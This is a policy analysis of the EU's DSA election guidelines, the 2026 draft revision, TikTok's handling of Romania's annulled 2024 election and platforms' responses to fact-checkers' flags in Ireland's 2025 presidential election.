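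The law firm Reed Smith says content made before 2 August 2026 does not need a mark or deepfake label added later. An old fake that resurfaces in the 2027 campaigns may therefore legally have neither. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, read the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 as requiring a label on content that looks or sounds like a real person, even when nobody meant to deceive. On that reading, the comedian in the example would also have to disclose the fake.

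The disclosure duty has limited use against the forger, who has good reason to ignore it. The marking duty could help more, because it applies to companies the election guidelines don't cover, including small makers of voice-cloning tools, and gives platforms marks to detect. A platform that only hosts the clip still has to deal with it under the DSA.

### Vague advice and contact with authorities

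In response to the draft guidelines in early 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, warned that the DSA was unlikely to be fully effective in the coming elections. It objected to delays in access to platform data and to the lack of guidance on how platforms should assess systemic risks. The final text partly addressed the first objection by recommending free data access for outside groups beyond what the law requires. It did little to address the second. The guidelines list dozens of ways to reduce risks but don't indicate how large a risk must be before a platform has to act or how much reduction is enough.

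The Commission says that suitable measures depend on the service and its risks, and that its own understanding may change with experience. This is reasonable for labels or team sizes, which a search engine and a video app will need to handle differently, but less convincing for response times, which any platform can measure. The Commission asked for response times but set no target, so a platform could report an average of four days and still have followed the guidelines.

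The other objection is to platforms' contact with officials. The Commission recommends that platforms have contact points for national and European authorities, including the Commission itself, and exchange information with them urgently where necessary. The Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee saw such contacts as a means of pressing companies to remove lawful speech. As a safeguard, the Commission says exchanges with national authorities should be limited to information that helps platforms reduce risks or helps authorities do their work. It also recommends that both sides report publicly on these contacts, and that platforms show their moderation does not affect the equality of candidates.

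That safeguard is written for national authorities and doesn't mention the Commission's own contacts with platforms. It would also be hard to apply to something like the list of "problematic" accounts that the Commission sent TikTok before Slovakia's 2023 election. The list could count as information about a risk, but a company under the Commission's supervision could easily take it for a request. Publishing such exchanges would let outsiders judge them for themselves, but publication is also voluntary.

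The European Board for Digital Services and the Commission have compiled a *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* to guide national authorities in protecting elections. In March 2026 President Macron urged the Commission to update the guidelines with stricter controls on algorithms and a stronger role for member states (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*). The European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders, also called for a swift revision.

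### The draft revision of November 2026

The Commission published a draft on 10 November 2026 and gave the public until 23 November to comment, about half the time it had allowed in 2024. It cited the rapid development of generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation in its press release, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. The five main changes, as described in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, compare with the 2024 text as follows:

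| Subject | Guidelines of 2024 | Draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign manipulation | Detect and disrupt manipulation of the service | Detect coordinated fake activity early and dismantle the networks behind it |
| Recommender systems | Assess them regularly and invite outside testing | Assess suspicious trends before they go viral, test for manipulation before every national election and record changes made in the six months before a vote |
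| AI-generated content | Label deepfakes and keep the label when users share them | Keep those labels and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Candidates | Enforce rules against impersonation | Give candidates dedicated channels and deal swiftly with threats, harassment and impersonation, on equal terms for all |
| Reporting | Review the election, with no deadline, and publish a version | Report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days and publish a version |

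Most of the advice on deepfake labels is old. The changes to recommender systems and reporting are more substantial because an outsider could check whether a platform had kept a record or met a deadline. If the final text keeps the 2024 list of figures for the post-election review, the 30-day report would include how quickly the platform responded to flags.

The Commission says that the draft builds on best practices developed under the code, "notably the Rapid Response System". The system would still not be a legal duty, because the revised text would remain guidelines. But the draft might make flags about trends more useful. A fact-checker who reports a trend now risks an inconclusive discussion, whereas a platform that followed the draft would already have a process for assessing suspicious trends. Candidates would have separate channels for alerting platforms directly. The candidate in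 the example of the faked recording could use one, but so could a rival who wanted a genuine recording taken down.

The Commission describes the guidelines as content-neutral, with "no suggestion or request to delete lawful content". That statement covers only deletion. Under the 2024 text, platforms should already consider making lawful but false election content less prominent, so the statement will do little to reassure people who object to officials influencing what voters see.

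EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for the revision on 2 December 2026. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) noted after its meeting of 19 November that the Commission was expected to adopt it before the end of the year. France elects a president in spring 2027, so the six months for which platforms would have to record changes to their recommender systems have already begun.

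## National elections: Romania in 2024 and later tests of the system

In 2024 the signatories seem to have activated the rapid response system for national elections in only two countries, France and Romania. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) lists its uses before the Irish presidential election of October 2025 as the European vote, followed by elections in France, Romania, Germany, Poland, Portugal and the Czech Republic. Austria, Lithuania and Ireland held parliamentary elections in the autumn of 2024, apparently without the system.

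Romania's election was a much harder test of the rapid response system than France's. The system stayed open for France after the European vote, and the best-documented flags concern some of the 116 TikTok accounts that Democracy Reporting International reported that summer.

### Romania, 24 November to 17 December 2024

On 24 November, exit polls for the first round of the presidential election put Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist hostile to NATO, in third place with 16 per cent. The official count put him first with 22.94 per cent, ahead of the liberal Elena Lasconi with 19.18 per cent, according to EDMO's *Undermining democracy*. Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending.

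The rapid response system was probably still closed on the evening of the first round. EDMO writes that the signatories agreed to activate it "in light of the developments related to the digital space", which suggests they decided after the vote. Silicon Republic's *EU ramps up TikTok monitoring over Romanian elections* (2024) reported that it was running by 5 December. Under the present rule, the system opens four weeks before an election, which would have been 27 October.

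On 29 November the Commission sent TikTok a formal request for information about how it handled manipulation and the risks of its recommender system. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, in an operation that showed signs of a state actor's involvement.

The next day the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve internal documents and data on election risks. The order ran from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 and applied across the EU. Alvarado Rincón points out in *The DSA Alone Won't Save Democracy* that it therefore also covered Germany's February election. Such an order protects evidence and does not imply a finding against the company.

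On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which it had declared valid four days earlier. The run-off was two days away, and voting abroad had already begun. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the court relied on Romanian electoral law rather than the DSA. On 17 December the Commission opened formal DSA proceedings against TikTok. They concern manipulation of its recommender system, its handling of political advertising and paid political content, and whether it took enough account of the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections.

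Funky Citizens, a Romanian civic group that belongs to EDMO's Bulgarian-Romanian hub, flagged more than 1,000 pieces of content through the system. The hub had identified breaches of electoral law and political content without the required marking, among other tactics. TikTok counted only 11 notifications about the presidential election, according to *TikTok report on Romania's presidential election* (Lupășteanu, 2025). Both figures may be right, because one notification can cover dozens of items and Funky Citizens may have sent many of its flags to other companies. TikTok said it had handled the 11 notifications rapidly, by banning or geo-blocking accounts and removing content. EDMO does not report what happened to the content that Funky Citizens flagged.

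### TikTok's account and its critics'

TikTok points to its 99 Romanian-language moderators and the control centre it opened for the election on 23 October. During 2024 it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians, and between late October and 17 December it took down more than 5,500 pieces of election-related content. Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* records that the company also said it had banned over 26,000 accounts that formed part of a network. According to VSquare, TikTok called reports about the election misleading and noted that most candidates used TikTok and campaigned on several platforms.

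These measures of effort don't address the main complaint, that TikTok's own systems helped one candidate. TikTok bans political advertising, but Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* identified 49 advertisements for Georgescu, aimed mainly at Romanians abroad, which reached 300,000 users. Some influencers took money to promote a candidate without disclosing the payment. TikTok's algorithm classed openly political videos as entertainment and kept distributing them on election day. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok, Telegram and Trust* adds that the platform failed to deal with irregularities even when national authorities repeatedly reported them.

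The campaign group Global Witness ran an experiment in which TikTok's main feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. Albert accepts the result but leaves open how much of the difference came from manipulation and how much from what ordinary users chose to watch. The distinction matters to the case because the DSA does not oblige a platform to give candidates equal reach.

Researchers at CheckFirst also found coordinated campaigns aimed at Romanians that repeatedly broke Meta's advertising rules. On 26 November, twenty-one Romanian civil society organisations criticised TikTok, the Commission and ANCOM (Romania's Digital Services Coordinator) for failing to engage early or openly enough.

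By early 2026 the Commission had not published a decision against any platform over elections, according to Quaritsch. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen confirmed in 2026 that the TikTok investigation was still open and the Commission was still collecting data, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, replied: "We need rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings."

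The delay in reaching a decision leaves auditors, platforms and flaggers without an official example of inadequate election measures. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it could not form an opinion on the company's election measures because it did not know what criteria the Commission was applying.

### Whether flags could have caught the campaign

Flags on individual videos would probably have missed most of the campaign. In one part of it, under a hashtag meaning "balance and verticality", influencers described an ideal president who resembled Georgescu, without naming him. Those videos had 2.4 million views. A fact-checker watching one of them would have found no false claim and, without proof of payment, no clear breach of a rule.

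Organisers on Telegram made detection harder by sending supporters material to post and telling them to personalise it first, so that platforms' filters would not treat it as spam. This also misleads human monitors, who see what look like separate posts from separate people. Telegram was not covered by the code or by the heaviest DSA duties.

Flagging accounts would have worked somewhat better. During the 2024 campaign, Democracy Reporting International reported 114 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties, and TikTok removed 105 of them (*323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*). That is a high rate, but the intelligence services described a network of 25,000 accounts. Flags for impersonation would also have missed many of the accounts that helped Georgescu most. Meyer-Resende and Alvarado Rincón found in *Manufactured Support* that numerous high-reach accounts complied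 with TikTok's rules because they did not pretend to be the candidate.

A flag on the trend had the best chance of working. Views of Georgescu's content rose by 52 million in the four days up to 18 November, so anyone following the hashtags could have noticed something unusual six days before the vote. A fact-checker could not have proved that the surge was artificial, but TikTok could have examined who was posting, from which devices and for what payment. For that to happen, someone would have had to notice the surge (EDMO admits that his rise went largely overlooked), the reporting channel would have had to be open, and TikTok would have had to treat a rise in popularity as a reason to investigate. Real enthusiasm for Georgescu would have looked the same at first, so investigating would have been better than removing content immediately.

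### How 606 accounts became 482

Flags are most likely to succeed when they concern accounts that impersonate politicians, although the reported figures differ. Democracy Reporting International's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the first half of 2025 lists 606 accounts that the organisation flagged: 138 in Germany, 323 in Romania's repeat election and 145 in Poland. TikTok removed 414 of them, or 68 per cent. Democracy Reporting International's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the same three elections, gives 482 flagged accounts and 394 removals, or 82 per cent.

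Most of the difference comes from Romania. The group found 323 accounts there, but 75 disappeared before it could collect full data and another 43 before it could flag them. It therefore reported only 205, of which TikTok removed 184. Subtracting the missing 118 from 606 leaves 488, six more than the later figure. The group does not explain those six, or why the earlier report has 20 more removals. It may have counted some accounts that vanished before it could flag them.

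So 606 is probably the number of accounts found and 482 the number flagged. Democracy Reporting International says in *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) that it reported 735 accounts over 2024 and 2025, of which TikTok removed 78.9 per cent. That total supports this reading, because adding the 116 accounts from summer 2024 and the 114 from Romania that autumn to 482 gives 712, which is close to 735, while adding them to 606 gives 836.

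A flagger with good evidence of impersonation can therefore expect TikTok to remove about four accounts in five. The researchers still found another 41 accounts on 6 May 2025, two days after the first round of Romania's repeat election. They complain that TikTok acts on reports but does too little on its own initiative. The 118 accounts that disappeared without being reported might weaken that complaint, but nobody outside the company can tell how many TikTok removed and how many their owners closed.

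### Ireland's presidential election of October 2025

O'Brien and Culloty, who work for EDMO's Irish hub, give the fullest public account of what happens to other kinds of flags. Their team worked with a fact-checking newsroom and civil society researchers to monitor the campaign. They compared each item with the platform's rules and flagged those that seemed to break them. Meta and TikTok provided reporting portals, while YouTube and LinkedIn provided named contacts. The Commission facilitated four online meetings between the hub and the companies.

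The hub flagged 177 items by its main count (one passage has 174), and platforms acted on 87. Of those 87, 49 were photographs or videos of ballots posted on polling day, which Irish law forbids until the polls close. Platforms removed or geo-blocked every one. The last column but one leaves them out:

| Platform | Flagged | Acted on | Rate | Rate without illegal ballot images | Average response |
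|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 37 | 22 | 59% | 12% (2 of 17) | 8 hours (Meta) |
| TikTok | 50 | 27 | 54% | 47% (20 of 43) | 6 hours |
| YouTube | 29 | 14 | 48% | 46% (13 of 28) | not given |
| Facebook | 54 | 24 | 44% | 9% (3 of 33) | 8 hours (Meta) |
| LinkedIn | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% (0 of 7) | about 20 hours |

Instagram ranks first almost entirely because of ballot photographs. Without them, the overall rate falls from 49 to 30 per cent, and Meta's two services drop far behind TikTok and YouTube.

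The hub flagged 85 items as electoral disinformation, and platforms acted on 13 of them, 12 on TikTok and one on Instagram. Facebook acted on none of the 26 items flagged on its platform. Six of the items reported to Meta repeated an invented quotation in which a High Court judge questioned whether the nomination process was constitutional. The hub sent Meta a fact-check by TheJournal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland, but Meta still found no breach.

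By contrast, the Spanish fact-checker Maldita found that Facebook had taken visible action on 88 per cent of the disinformation Maldita reported before the 2024 European election, often by attaching a fact-check. The countries and the content differed, so the two figures don't prove a decline, but flaggers can't rely on the earlier rate.

Platforms acted on 13 of the 26 AI-generated items. YouTube acted on eight of its nine and TikTok on five of its ten, while Meta and LinkedIn took no action on their combined seven. One of YouTube's cases closely resembled the late-campaign fake that fact-checkers had feared in June 2024. Three days before the vote, an account called "RTENewsAI" posted a realistic false news report in which a leading candidate announced her withdrawal. YouTube terminated the account quickly after receiving a report, though the account had apparently been active since early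 September.

Most answers came within a day, though many reported items stayed up for several days. Explanations were harder to obtain. The hub sent TikTok five posts falsely claiming that the government had banned candidates from running. TikTok removed one, left four up and could not say how they differed. According to Alvarado Rincón, the Commission had called for "detailed feedback" through the system in February 2025. TikTok's response fell well short of that.

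The platforms also judged each item separately from the account behind it, even when the account had a record of abuse or earned money from its videos. The same weakness would have hidden the Romanian campaign. TikTok banned some accounts, but two of the banned users appeared to be using the platform again six months later.

Advertising is even harder to monitor. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU shortly before the Irish vote. Google deleted its archive of earlier ones, and Meta removed the records of at least 83 campaign advertisements. The hub raised two queries with Meta. In response to one, Meta restored a candidate's records and blamed a technical error. It did not answer the other. Flaggers now have fewer records to check when they suspect that a platform has run a banned advertisement.

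According to Gript, the US House Judiciary Committee makes the opposite complaint about Ireland, objecting that officials asked platforms to work with "left-wing NGOs and biased fact-checkers" before the votes of 2024 and 2025. Officials did press companies to prepare for the election, but platforms again did not treat fact-checkers' flags as binding and took no action on 72 of the 85 disinformation items.

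### Narrow rules or weak enforcement

A platform can refuse a flag because its rules permit the content or because it fails to apply rules that forbid the content. The Irish refusals seem to include both.

Meta's rule on election misinformation covers claims likely to interfere with people's ability to take part in an election. A false quotation about the nomination process may damage trust in the election without stopping anyone from voting, so Meta could leave it up without breaking its own rule. The DSA requires more, and O'Brien and Culloty see a "disconnect" between its broad scope and the companies' narrow rules. If the rule is the problem, better flagging won't get such posts removed, and the complaint should go to the Commission.

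LinkedIn more likely failed to enforce its rules. They broadly forbid "content that is false, misleading, or intended to deceive", yet it acted on none of the five disinformation items it received. YouTube's refusal to act on videos claiming that candidates had been barred from standing is also hard to defend, since its rules mention false claims about candidates' eligibility. TikTok bans content that could mislead voters, but the wording of that rule can't explain why it treated the five nearly identical posts differently, because the rule applied to all of them.

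Some refusals may have been right. The hub chose items it believed to be in breach, and a reasonable moderator could disagree. Most of the AI-generated material was of poor quality and obviously artificial, while Meta reserves its labels for realistic fakes that carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public. Without the platforms' reasons, a reader can't tell justified refusals from careless ones.

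### What to record

Anyone who uses the system, or wants to judge it, should keep the same five pieces of information for every flag:

- **Flags sent.** Count notifications and the items inside them separately, and leave out accounts that disappeared before the flag. Otherwise 11 notifications and 1,000 pieces of content can describe the same election.
- **Time to reply.** Note the hour of the flag, the first answer and any action.
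- **Action taken.** Distinguish removal, labelling, geo-blocking, reduced visibility and account bans, and keep illegal content apart from the rest. Check again some months later for banned users who have returned.
- **Reach before action.** Save the number of views when sending the flag and again when the platform decides, because the public count disappears with the post. The Irish totals lack this figure, so they can't show whether a removal came before or after most people had seen the item.
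- **Reasons given.** Write down the rule cited in the flag and the rule cited in the answer, and ask for oral explanations in writing.

This is a lot to ask of fact-checkers and civil society groups, many of whom take part unpaid. The platforms already have the times, view counts and decisions, and could supply most of the record.
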